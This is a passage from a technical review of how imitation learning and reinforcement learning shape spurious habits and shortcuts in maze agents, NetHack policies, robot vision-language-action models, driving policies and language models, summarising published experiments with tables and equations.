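The agents' preferences were largely coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing one object over another as a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in an average of 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The average covers 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with an extra, unrewarded object in some mazes.

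The agents' preferences depended on both training stages:

- **Old values persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross.
- **Shared features grew stronger and blocked new ones.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than an agent trained only on the red cross. It valued the cross shape much less.
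- **Order mattered when the goals shared a feature.** Reversing the two stages could then change the final preferences significantly. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

A simple model accounts for all of these effects. Suppose that an agent's behaviour depends on a short list of numbers $w$, and let $\phi$ mark the features of the goal object. A matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The value of the object is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. Training raises this value until it reaches a target $1/\tau$, which changes the numbers approximately as follows:

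$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-v}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

To see how blocking arises, assume that the network learns all features equally easily and never confuses them, that all values start at zero, and that the target is 1. Training on a red cross then raises the values of red and the cross shape to 0.5 each. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 0.5, so the red cross starts halfway to the target. Red and the cross shape then split the remaining 0.5.

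| Training in this simplified model | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 0.5 in either order, which agrees with the experiment, where order had no strong effect.

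Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to all 298 agents. The model's average prediction error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting that every outcome was equally likely. A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so earlier training mattered. But a version that included both stages without their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order therefore explains only a small part of the variation among these agents, or else the full model doesn't capture its effects well.

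In the main analysis, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so a lasting preference for blue diamonds did not reduce the agent's reward. This makes the persistence less surprising. In the model, adding the old object to the maze as an unrewarded alternative would lower that object's value, because choosing it would compete with reaching the goal. The preference resembles the useless but harmless habits discussed earlier, which RL gives the agent no incentive to drop.

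If imitation leaves similar traces, two predictions follow for the brake-light car. First, if the simulator never shows the light, the car could learn through RL to start braking for pedestrians without changing its response to the light. It would then respond to the light again on the road. Second, if relying on the light already earns nearly full reward, RL may change the policy too little for it to ever learn to respond to pedestrians. The study did not test either prediction directly. A cloned policy's habits might also be more or less persistent than an RL policy's.

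The results are also limited because each agent had a single random seed and all agents used the same small network. These agents usually relied more on shape than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the diagonal line. Colour and shape were also both part of the goals, so the experiment shows how values persist and compete, but not how an agent abandons a feature that was never part of its goal.

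### Losing what imitation taught

A study of the dungeon game NetHack provides direct evidence on imitation followed by RL. The game generates a new layout every time, so a player has to learn general skills such as fighting, finding food and exploring. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) started from a policy that other researchers had trained by behavioural cloning on 115 billion transitions from AutoAscend, a program that plays by handwritten rules. They then trained it further with a version of PPO, rewarding increases in the game's score.

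| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning only | 5,218 |
| RL from random weights | 776 |
| Cloning, then plain RL | 647 |
| Cloning, then RL with protected weights | 3,976 |
| Cloning, then RL with replayed expert games | 7,610 |
| Cloning, then RL with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain RL erased nearly everything the policy had learned from imitation, and the result was no better than RL from random weights. Wołczyk and colleagues explain this by dividing the game into early and later situations. The cloned policy was trained on AutoAscend's play deep in the dungeon, but small errors usually kept it on the first level. Early RL therefore trained it almost entirely on that level. Because the network uses the same weights on every level, those updates also changed its behaviour on deeper levels, where it had no practice that could correct the damage.

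To check this, the researchers saved 200 games at the moment AutoAscend first reached the fourth level. At different points in training, they had the policies continue from these saves. Plain RL lowered the scores. Kickstarting and replay consistently improved them, while protecting the weights helped only temporarily.

A toy example from the same paper shows how the rule learned in the first stage can determine how much the policy forgets. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to take it home. It observes $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and moves right with probability $\sigma(wo+b)$, where $o$ is the observation and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the first stage covers only the return journey. The agent can succeed there either by learning to go left when it observes $c$, which makes $w$ negative, or by learning to always go left, which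 makes $b$ negative.

In the second stage, the agent must make the whole trip. If it relies mainly on $w$, it already tends to go right on the way out. If it relies mainly on $b$, it goes left, and RL has to raise $b$, which undoes what it learned about the return. The smaller $c$ is, the more gradient descent makes the agent rely on $b$. If $w$ and $b$ start at zero, training on the return journey with $c=0.5$ would put 80% of the agent's tendency to go left into $b$. In the experiments, smaller values of $c$ led to more forgetting. Placing the apple further away did too, because the agent took longer to reach the part of the task it had already learned. The agent therefore forgot partly because it had learned a rule that ignored the relevant cue.

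The three remedies all limit how far RL can change the policy, but in different ways. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that protects weights, adds a cost for changing those that mattered most to the cloned policy. The replay method adds a behavioural cloning loss on AutoAscend's recorded games throughout RL. Kickstarting keeps a frozen copy $\pi_*$ of the cloned policy and adds the loss

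$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right],$$

where the situations $s$ come from the current policy's own games. It differs from the usual KL penalty mainly in taking the divergence in the opposite direction. In NetHack, the weight of the kickstarting loss shrank as training continued, so the policy gradually became freer to depart from what it had copied.

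The scores may not measure the effect of retention alone, because Wołczyk and colleagues also turned off PPO's bonus for varied actions in the runs with retention methods, but not in plain RL. Still, the tests on deeper levels support their explanation, and the researchers found the same pattern in other tasks.

One of these was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer moves through rooms full of traps and rewards are very rare. The first stage of training was also RL, but only on the seventh room and those after it. The agent then had to play from the first room. During plain RL, its success rate in the seventh room fell considerably before it had learned to get there. The rate started to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent began reaching that room, but never returned to its original level. With replay, the rate stayed close to its original level.

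Kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge because it made the policy copy the frozen one even in the early rooms, where the frozen policy had never trained. It worked in NetHack because the cloned policy was reasonably good from the start. The frozen policy is thus a useful guide only in situations the first stage covered. Wołczyk and colleagues note that Baker and colleagues (2022) also used a term to limit forgetting when they fine-tuned their Minecraft model.

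### Should RL keep or discard a habit?

Retention methods protect spurious habits along with skills. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can stop a policy from improving if what it learned first was poor. Skills can also be hard to tell from useless habits. In NetHack's puzzle levels, based on the game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes into place, which earns no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that is important much later. Under plain RL, the policy lost this skill as it learned behaviour that was rewarded sooner. Replay preserved the skill better than kickstarting did, because AutoAscend's games contained Sokoban levels and the policy's own early games didn't.

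Early in training, solving the puzzle did no more to raise the policy's reward than the pointless web searches did in the language-model experiment. Engineers who want RL to remove pointless behaviour and keep useful behaviour need either to let the policy practise for longer, so that the delayed benefit appears, or to judge for themselves which demonstrated behaviour matters.

Wołczyk and colleagues did not measure a reliance gap, and a small gap after plain RL could mean only that the policy plays badly. A useful test would compare plain RL, replay and kickstarting on pairs of NetHack screens that differ only in one incidental symbol, and would also report game scores.

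### Rewards without practice

Offline RL trains a policy on recorded actions and their rewards, without new attempts by the policy. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) compared offline RL with imitation on Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, with computer-generated levels. They trained policies on recordings from 200 levels of each game and tested them on 100 new levels.

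When learning from recordings of a fully trained PPO agent, behavioural cloning did better on new levels than all three offline RL methods tested, though every method that learned from recordings did worse than PPO itself. Cloning still did better than offline RL when the data also included recordings of an agent that was only half as good. This mix should favour offline RL, since the rewards show which actions to avoid copying. Cloning also did better on WebShop, a simulated shopping website where policies had to follow new written instructions.

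Cloning's lead doesn't prove that it learned better features. On the mixed recordings, all the methods had a similar gap in performance between training levels and new ones, so cloning may have led mainly because it learned the training levels better. When training and testing used a single level with mixed recordings, offline RL matched or beat cloning in most games. The comparison with PPO is also uneven, because PPO could keep exploring while the other methods learned from a fixed set of recordings.

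Recordings from more levels improved results on new levels, while more recordings from the same levels did not. But variety helps with a spurious feature only if it breaks the feature's correlation with the goal. The 100,000 levels in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun training did not break that correlation.

Offline RL can also introduce its own spurious pattern. Many methods deliberately assign low values to actions that are rare in the recordings, because their true value is uncertain. According to *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026), whether this caution does harm may depend on how the recordings are distributed. Their test used a simulated arm that trained in four positions around a circle and then had to reach the centre from any position. The correct movement relative to the arm is the same from every position.

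Lowering the values in the same way in all four positions left the trained network close to optimal in new positions, even when the reductions were ten times the maximum return. Lowering them unevenly taught the network differences between positions that had nothing to do with the task, and its performance in new positions fell as the reductions grew. Uneven recordings could create the same problem, since an action may seem worse in one position only because the demonstrator rarely tried it there.

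If the missing attempts hold offline methods back, practice in a learned simulation should help. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a model of a game from recordings, then lets the agent practise inside that model, concentrating on the most informative situations. This method consistently outperformed offline RL on new levels of seven Procgen games. In CoinRun, behavioural cloning averaged only 5.31 of a possible 10 points on new levels. Simulated practice might still not correct an agent that runs past the coin. If every coin in the recordings is at the right-hand end, the model would probably put it there in the simulation too.

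## Robots and driving

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Engineers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, train it to imitate demonstrations from many robots, and then fine-tune it for a particular task. Fine-tuning can use imitation or RL, so researchers can compare the two on the same model and task.

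### What imitation-trained robots follow

Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, has more than a million episodes, but its parts come from separate projects with different robots, rooms and cameras. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this structure leads policies to learn shortcuts. They asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of it. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another part.

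To explain this, they write $u$ for what matters to the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ for what doesn't, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each part of the data, $u$ and $v$ vary independently. But if two parts have no viewpoints or tasks in common, the viewpoint shows which part a scene comes from, and therefore which tasks are possible. For two parts of equal size, the normalised mutual information between $u$ and $v$, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other), is

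$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within each part, in bits. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to a third.

The formula overstates the benefit of this kind of variety. In both cases, the viewpoint still identifies the part and so gives exactly one bit of information about the task. That narrows the eight tasks to four, and the policy needs the instruction only to choose among those. Overlap between the parts is a better remedy because it reduces this information. If both parts use the same viewpoints equally often, the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task.

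Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a VLA already trained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own viewpoint, object and instruction. When they paired an instruction with the other set's viewpoint, the robot often did the task that matched the viewpoint, and it succeeded in only 20% of trials. They then added demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared, although the new demonstrations never showed the original tasks from the other viewpoint.

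Adding variety carelessly can increase reliance on spurious features. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. A smaller VLA's success on mismatched pairs of task and viewpoint fell to zero. As with the 100,000 CoinRun levels, more variety didn't help because it left the correlation in place.

The data alone don't determine which shortcut a policy learns. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. They counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

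| Policy | Success, original pairing | Success, swapped | Followed viewpoint, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5, a later version | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |

SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint, but it still failed 90% of the swapped trials. Judged by success rate alone, all four policies would seem to have much the same problem. SmolVLA did use shortcuts on a real robot when the cup's colour and the background were both correlated with the target in training. It followed these cues in 27.5% of mismatched trials, while the version with the older vision-language model did so in every mismatched trial.

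Gerigk and colleagues' remedy trains a classifier to recognise the task from the policy's image features, while training the features to make the classifier fail. This reduced π0's rate of following the viewpoint from 99% to 0% and raised its success on swapped trials to 48%. New classifiers could still recover the task from the finished policy's image features, so the policy had stopped acting on the cue without losing the information. The method failed in one of three runs with π0.5, where the policy still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time.

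A robot policy can even use the instruction as a shortcut, by associating it with a location instead of finding the object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object and left the instruction unchanged. Five of six VLAs almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

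To find out what was guiding the arm, the researchers kept the scene the same and requested a different object. Three of the policies, including SmolVLA, went to the place used in the scene's usual task, so they largely ignored the instruction. The π0 policies went to where the requested object had been in that object's own training scenes, so they used the instruction to recall a place instead of to find an object. SmolVLA failed this test although it resisted the viewpoint cue in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment, so resistance to one spurious feature is weak evidence of resistance to others.

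π0.5 could in fact locate the moved object. Its attention from the object's name shifted to the object's new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes inside the network in turn, using a stricter count under which the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. When image features could no longer read the instruction, the count fell to 0. When they instead stopped the instruction from influencing the action directly, it rose to 64. In the original scenes, blocking that direct route hardly mattered, with 199 of 200 reaches. The policy had learned both the right rule and a shortcut, and the shortcut usually won.

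This is a promising starting point for RL if objects move during practice. If every scene were equally hard, a policy that reaches the moved object in 14.5% of attempts would succeed at least once in 71% of groups of eight attempts. π0 never reached the moved object under the stricter count, so RL would have no successes to reinforce.

A policy can rely just as strongly on habits of movement. In *PERTURBOT*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up a named object and put it in a named container. When they placed another object near the camera on the robot's wrist, the policy went for that object in 68% of trials. When the gripper closed on nothing, the robot lifted anyway in 82%. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised task success from 42% to 48%, but lowered the two error rates only to 66% and 80%. Successful demonstrations always show a lift after the gripper closes,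 so more of them can't teach the robot to check whether it is holding anything.

Empty lifts fell from 82% to 44% after the researchers added short segments of random motion and failed attempts, with instructions rewritten to describe the movement they actually contained. Removing the wrist camera reduced mistaken reaches from 68% to 12%, but task success fell from 42% to 26% because the policy lost useful information along with the distraction.

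All of these policies learned by imitation. A robot practising with RL would often grasp nothing and would get no reward for lifting an empty gripper, so RL should be able to correct this habit.

### Imitation and RL on the same robot task

The most detailed comparison uses OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model whose language model has 7 billion parameters. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a simulated arm had to put a named object on a plate. Each training episode used one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, and positions varied. The plate was always the same yellow one. The policy received only the current image and the instruction, so it could not recover its last action by comparing frames.

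A motion-planning program generated the demonstrations for the imitation version. Liu and colleagues trained on up to 64,000 of them, found that performance stopped improving at about 16,000, and used the policy trained on that number. The RL version used PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. PPO did better than GRPO and DPO on this task. The researchers suggest that GRPO's advantage estimates became unstable because each action changes the situation for the next one.

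OpenVLA's released weights did badly on the task, so PPO normally started from a copy that had first imitated 140 demonstrations. With this warm-up, training converged in about half as many steps as without it, but the final reward was similar. Both starting points had already been through OpenVLA's large-scale imitation training, so this doesn't show that RL would work without imitation. The two policies could also have relied on different features despite reaching similar rewards.

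The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. The last two columns show how much each policy's success rate dropped from the training setting.

| Test | Imitation | RL | Imitation, share lost | RL, share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Vision: new table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Vision: strong texture on objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 29% | 33% |
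| Vision: strong noise over the image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| Semantics: new object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| Semantics: new receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 21% | 20% |
| Semantics: reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
| Execution: new positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 27% | 14% |
| Execution: new starting pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Execution: object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

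RL had the higher success rate in every test, but it also started almost 16 points ahead. After allowing for this lead, it was no more robust than imitation to visual changes overall. It was more robust to new objects and reworded instructions, and much more robust when the arm or the object was somewhere unexpected.

The earlier analysis would predict the visual result, because the policy's actions don't affect the look of a table or the colour of the buildings around a car. Liu and colleagues also suspect that neither method made the policy robust to visual variation beyond that in the training scenes.

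### Better recovery or less reliance?

The results with new objects suggest that RL may have improved the robot's handling of difficult situations without changing which features it relies on. The imitation policy grasped the new object in 81.8% of episodes and the RL policy in 87.5%, a difference of six points, but the difference in completed tasks was 26 points. After a grasp, the imitation policy finished the task about 55% of the time and the RL policy about 82%. In one recorded example, the imitation policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. Much of RL's apparent gain in "semantics" therefore seems to come from better handling after the grasp.

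The tests with an extra item come closest to measuring reliance on a shortcut. Every training scene had one object and one receptacle, so a policy could succeed by moving whatever object was there to the only receptacle, without using either name. This strategy fails when a scene has a second object or receptacle. The success rate without the extra item minus the rate with it gives a rough reliance gap.

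| Extra item | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Second object, both familiar | 78.1% → 61.5% (−16.6) | 93.8% → 75.0% (−18.8) |
| Second object, both new | 45.3% → 29.7% (−15.6) | 71.4% → 57.8% (−13.6) |
| New receptacle beside the usual plate | 78.1% → 67.2% (−10.9) | 93.8% → 81.2% (−12.6) |
| Second receptacle, both new | 61.5% → 45.8% (−15.7) | 75.0% → 59.9% (−15.1) |

The RL policy lost about as many points as the imitation policy in all four comparisons. When both objects were new, however, it lost a smaller share of its starting level (19% compared with 34%), so the result depends somewhat on whether losses are measured in points or percentages. An extra item also adds clutter, which can cause failures unrelated to the instruction. Still, there is little sign that RL made the policy depend more on the object's name. In training, taking the only object on the table always earned full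 reward, so the reward did not encourage the policy to use the name.

The execution results are harder to classify. In the planner's demonstrations, the arm's position probably predicts its next movement well. A policy that relied more on the arm's position than on the object's would do well in training, keep to its usual path when the object moved, and fail when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. The imitation policy failed in these ways. During RL, the arm covered a wider area and a greater range of gripper angles, which would have weakened the link between its position and the right movement. If this explanation is right, RL reduced reliance on a spurious feature that came from the planner's behaviour.

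But the imitation policy may never have learned what to do in those situations, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues favour. Success rates can't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by showing each policy pairs of images with the arm in the same pose and the object in two different places, both within the range seen in training. A policy that relies on the arm's position would choose almost the same movement for both images.

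*PERTURBOT* introduces a score that could serve this purpose. It uses some edits that should leave the action unchanged, such as adding a distractor away from the path, and others that should change it by a known amount, such as moving the target. Let $R$ be the size of the response to the irrelevant edits, relative to the size of the correct action, and $S$ the fraction of the required change that the policy makes after the relevant ones, both limited to between 0 and 1. The score is

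$$\mathrm{GF}=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores the camera scores zero because it has $S=0$, even though its $R=0$ looks ideal. A policy with $R=0.2$ and $S=0.5$ scores 0.62. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided shortcut failures in robot trials, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Computing the score requires only the policy's responses to edited inputs, so researchers could do it for the same OpenVLA model before and after PPO without running robot trials.

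Liu and colleagues also missed a good opportunity to test whether RL removes a copied habit. The motion planner's demonstrations included many steps in which the arm barely moved, and policies that imitated them often got stuck. To fix this, the researchers deleted about a third of the recorded actions before training. If they had left them in for one run, they could have checked whether PPO removed the habit of standing still. GRPO might struggle to remove it, as it would with the car that never leaves the kerb.

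### Driving practice in reconstructed streets

Driving researchers have combined imitation and RL for years. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), a team including Waymo researchers used RL to make an imitation policy more robust in difficult driving scenarios. Policies that drive from camera images are hard to train with RL, partly because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and simulators built on game engines don't look realistic enough.

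*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy using 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded street from many small translucent blobs so that a computer can show it from new positions. The policy first learned to recognise roads and vehicles, then imitated 2,000 hours of human driving. In the last stage, it practised in 3,968 reconstructed scenes chosen for their dense traffic and high risk of collision. The policy was penalised and the attempt ended if the car hit a moving or stationary obstacle, strayed too far from the human driver's path, or turned too far from that path's direction.

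The last stage alternated between PPO steps on the policy's own attempts and imitation steps on the human recordings. The imitation steps were meant to keep the driving smooth and human-like, similar to the role of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the ratio of PPO to imitation steps and tested each policy in 337 further scenes.

| PPO steps : imitation steps | Collision rate | Average distance from human path |
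|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 22.9% | 0.238 |
| 1 : 0 | 14.3% | 0.345 |
| 2 : 1 | 13.7% | 0.274 |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9% | 0.257 |
| 8 : 1 | 12.5% | 0.323 |

Adding RL lowered the collision rate at every ratio, and a 4:1 mix did better than RL alone while staying closer to the human path. It is less clear which ratio is best. There were collisions in about 30 scenes at 4:1 and 42 at 8:1, and with only one result per ratio, that difference could be chance. The drop from imitation alone, which had collisions in about 77 scenes, is much larger.

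Practice alone did not reduce collisions. When Gao and colleagues removed only the penalty for hitting moving obstacles, the collision rate was 23.8%, slightly higher than with imitation alone. The policy still practised in the same dangerous scenes, but the reward was now the same for a near miss as for a crash with another vehicle. This result fits the earlier condition that practice corrects a habit only if the reward changes when the policy departs from it.

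Plain PPO with the full set of penalties, mixed with imitation, still had a collision rate of 24.9%. Adding training objectives that specified how the policy should change cut the rate to 8.9%. These objectives raised the probability of slower actions if the car hit something in front, and of faster actions if something hit it from behind. Similar rules steered the car away from obstacles beside it and returned it towards the human path. With these objectives but without PPO, the rate was 18.7%. So the engineers supplied some of the causal knowledge, for example that braking avoids an obstacle ahead, and the policy did not have to discover it from reward.

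### Training imitation and RL side by side

RAD updates the same network with both imitation and RL objectives. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these objectives can conflict, and that a policy fine-tuned by RL stays limited by the imitation policy it started from. The paper's system, PaIR-Drive, trains two branches separately. One learns to imitate the human driver's path. The other starts from that path and uses GRPO to learn changes that score better, such as moving left or slowing down. When the system is driving, there is no human path, so the second branch starts from the path proposed by the first, and a learned reward model picks the final plan from the resulting options.

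They tested it on NAVSIM, which scores short plans on safety, progress and comfort. A collision or leaving the road can bring a plan's score down to zero. With the same imitation policy, Transfuser, the scores out of 100 were:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.0 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 87.9 |
| Imitation and GRPO in parallel | 89.7 |

The lead of 1.8 points is weak evidence for parallel training, because the systems differ in other ways. PaIR-Drive builds its options as a branching tree, and versions without the tree scored only 87.9 and 88.8, even when allowed to keep the best of six plans. Adding just the reward model also helped another imitation policy, DiffusionDrive, raising its score from 88.1 to 90.2, and the whole system raised it to 91.2. Lian and colleagues say the reward model isn't the decisive factor, but they base this on the system's best-of-six score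 of 94.0.

Because the branches are separate, RL never updates the imitation branch, which keeps any spurious features it learned. In training, the RL branch starts from good human paths, so it encounters the imitation branch's mistakes only once the system is in use. It can improve a plan that is roughly right, but it isn't trained to correct a car that fails to start moving because it is copying its own last action.

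PaIR-Drive corrected some errors in the demonstrations. Lian and colleagues selected scenes in which the recorded human driver had a low extended score on the benchmark, for instance for running a red light, and used the human's path as the starting point. PaIR-Drive raised the average score from 50.0 to 60.8. Compliance with traffic lights rose from 70.4 to 77.5 and lane keeping from 46.2 to 66.5. The benchmark scores both directly, so the result shows that RL can remove copied behaviour when the reward penalises it, but not whether RL also removes habits that the reward ignores.

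High NAVSIM scores are also a poor guide to how a policy drives over longer periods, when its own actions determine what it sees next. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several policies in AlpaSim, a simulator that tests this. DrivoR scored 93.7 on NAVSIM but failed 217 of 433 scenes by causing a collision, leaving the road or straying from the route. Their own policy scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and failed about 35 scenes. The comparison favours their policy because it was trained in AlpaSim, but the gap is very large.

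### Do fewer collisions mean that causal confusion is cured?

Gao and colleagues present RAD as a remedy for causal confusion, the problem de Haan and colleagues illustrated with the brake light. Gao and colleagues give the example of a policy that plans its path by extending the one it has just driven. RL made collisions much rarer, but none of their experiments changed a suspected cue to see whether the policy still followed it, so the improvement may not come from reduced causal confusion.

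The policy may simply have become more cautious. None of RAD's nine measures covers progress, and RAD measures distance from the human path to the nearest point on it, so a car that followed the path slowly would not score worse. The policy might still use the wrong features to decide when to brake, but hit fewer things because it was moving more slowly.

Practice may also have helped by showing the policy new situations, with reward playing a smaller part. Lao Siji, which used no RL, provides evidence for this. It started with openpilot, a driver-assistance model already used on real roads. After fine-tuning on human recordings, the model failed 91 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes. The researchers then let it drive in other reconstructed scenes, and a program with access to the map supplied a path back to the route for many of the situations the model reached. Training on these corrections, as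 in DAgger, reduced failures to an average of 35 across three runs. Without the corrections, failures returned close to their earlier level, and longer training made no measurable difference.

That is a reduction of 61%, about the same as the drop in collisions between RAD's imitation-only policy and its best mix. The tests are too different to compare the methods, but they show that a large fall in failures doesn't require RL. Isolating the effect of reward would require a version of RAD that learned by imitation from corrections in the situations it reached during practice. RAD's imitation-only version trained on human recordings, which rarely show how to get out of trouble.

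Collision counts can also be low because of a hand-written rule, even if the policy hasn't learned when to brake. In *Lao Siji*, the corrections concerned steering, and failures such as leaving the road fell from 56 to 16, while collisions with a vehicle in front stayed at 15. That number was low mainly because a rule limits the car's speed behind another vehicle. When the researchers removed the rule, front collisions rose to 76.

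RL in such simulators could even create a new shortcut. In RAD's reconstructed streets, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and don't react to the policy. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive into it, and training then favours going faster. The policy could therefore learn to match the recorded driver's speed to avoid being hit from behind. On a real road, most drivers would slow down, so the link between braking and being hit would largely disappear. Tests in the simulator would miss this problem because they replay traffic in the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the lack of reactions as a limitation, but they didn't test for this effect.

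RAD's design allows a direct test of causal confusion because the policy receives the car's own state separately from the camera images. Researchers could keep the images fixed and change the recorded speed slightly, then keep the speed fixed and add or remove a pedestrian in the reconstructed scene. They would need to run both tests before and after the last training stage, with the imitation-only version as a control. If RL corrected the confusion, braking should depend more on the pedestrian than before. Some dependence on speed should remain, because a faster car needs to brake earlier.

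## Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in language models

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. They trained one copy of a partly trained model with more imitation and another with RL, then tested both on a changed version of the task. The planted-cue studies lack this comparison. Later studies have reproduced parts of the result but dispute its cause.

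### A card game and a walk through New York

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards, as text or as an image, and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The prompt gives the value of the jack, queen and king. In training they were always worth 10, so an ace, 3, 6 and king could be solved with 3 × 10 − 6 × 1. In the test they were worth 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand needed a different equation, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

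In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets, which are shown in photographs or described in text. At each point it picks an action from a list in the prompt. The list uses compass directions such as "northeast" during training and relative directions such as "slightly left" during testing.

Two further tests changed only the model's visual input. One trained it on black suits and tested it on red ones, and the other trained it on New York routes and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

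Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that takes text and images, on expert answers. They then trained one copy further with SFT and the other with PPO. During PPO training, a program checked each answer, and the model could try again after an error, with at most five attempts per hand of cards or two per navigation step. The table compares the two copies after equal amounts of computation.

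| Test | Shared SFT start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| New direction words, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New direction words, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved every score and further SFT lowered every one, but the scores for direction words count single steps, not whole routes. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes with the new words. In the test on new cities, RL raised the number of completed routes from three to fourteen, while SFT lowered it from three to two, a drop that could easily be chance.

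The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may also exaggerate how much ability the model lost, because one repeated error could account for almost the whole drop. An attempt at a route ends when the model has used up its tries at a step, and the sample routes begin with a turn. A model that kept answering with compass words would fail at the first turn and never reach the steps where the right action was to go forward.

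### Did RL remove a habit or avoid learning one?

The reward could not have taught the model to read the list of actions, because compass words were correct throughout training ($\rho=1$ in the earlier notation) and always using them earned as much as reading the list. The shared starting model already got most steps right with the new words, so it must have been reading the list before RL began. RL probably improved the model's navigation without changing that ability, while further SFT replaced the ability with a fixed habit of using compass words.

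On this reading, RL created less reliance on the training rule than SFT did, but it didn't remove any. Chu and colleagues tested removal more directly by starting RL from a checkpoint that they had deliberately over-trained with SFT, which got less than 1% of steps right with the new direction words. RL did not restore its accuracy, and the model kept applying the training rule. The reward analysis predicts this, since giving up compass words would have earned no reward. But this was only one extreme checkpoint, and RL can recover some of the out-of-distribution accuracy lost during milder SFT, as the next section describes.

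RL doesn't always preserve instruction-following either, as Chang and colleagues' experiment with boxed answers showed.

Without SFT, RL on the text version of the card game failed completely. The original model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. Chu and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had suggested that SFT is unnecessary before RL, and attribute the difference to the two projects' starting models.

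### What else differed between the two copies

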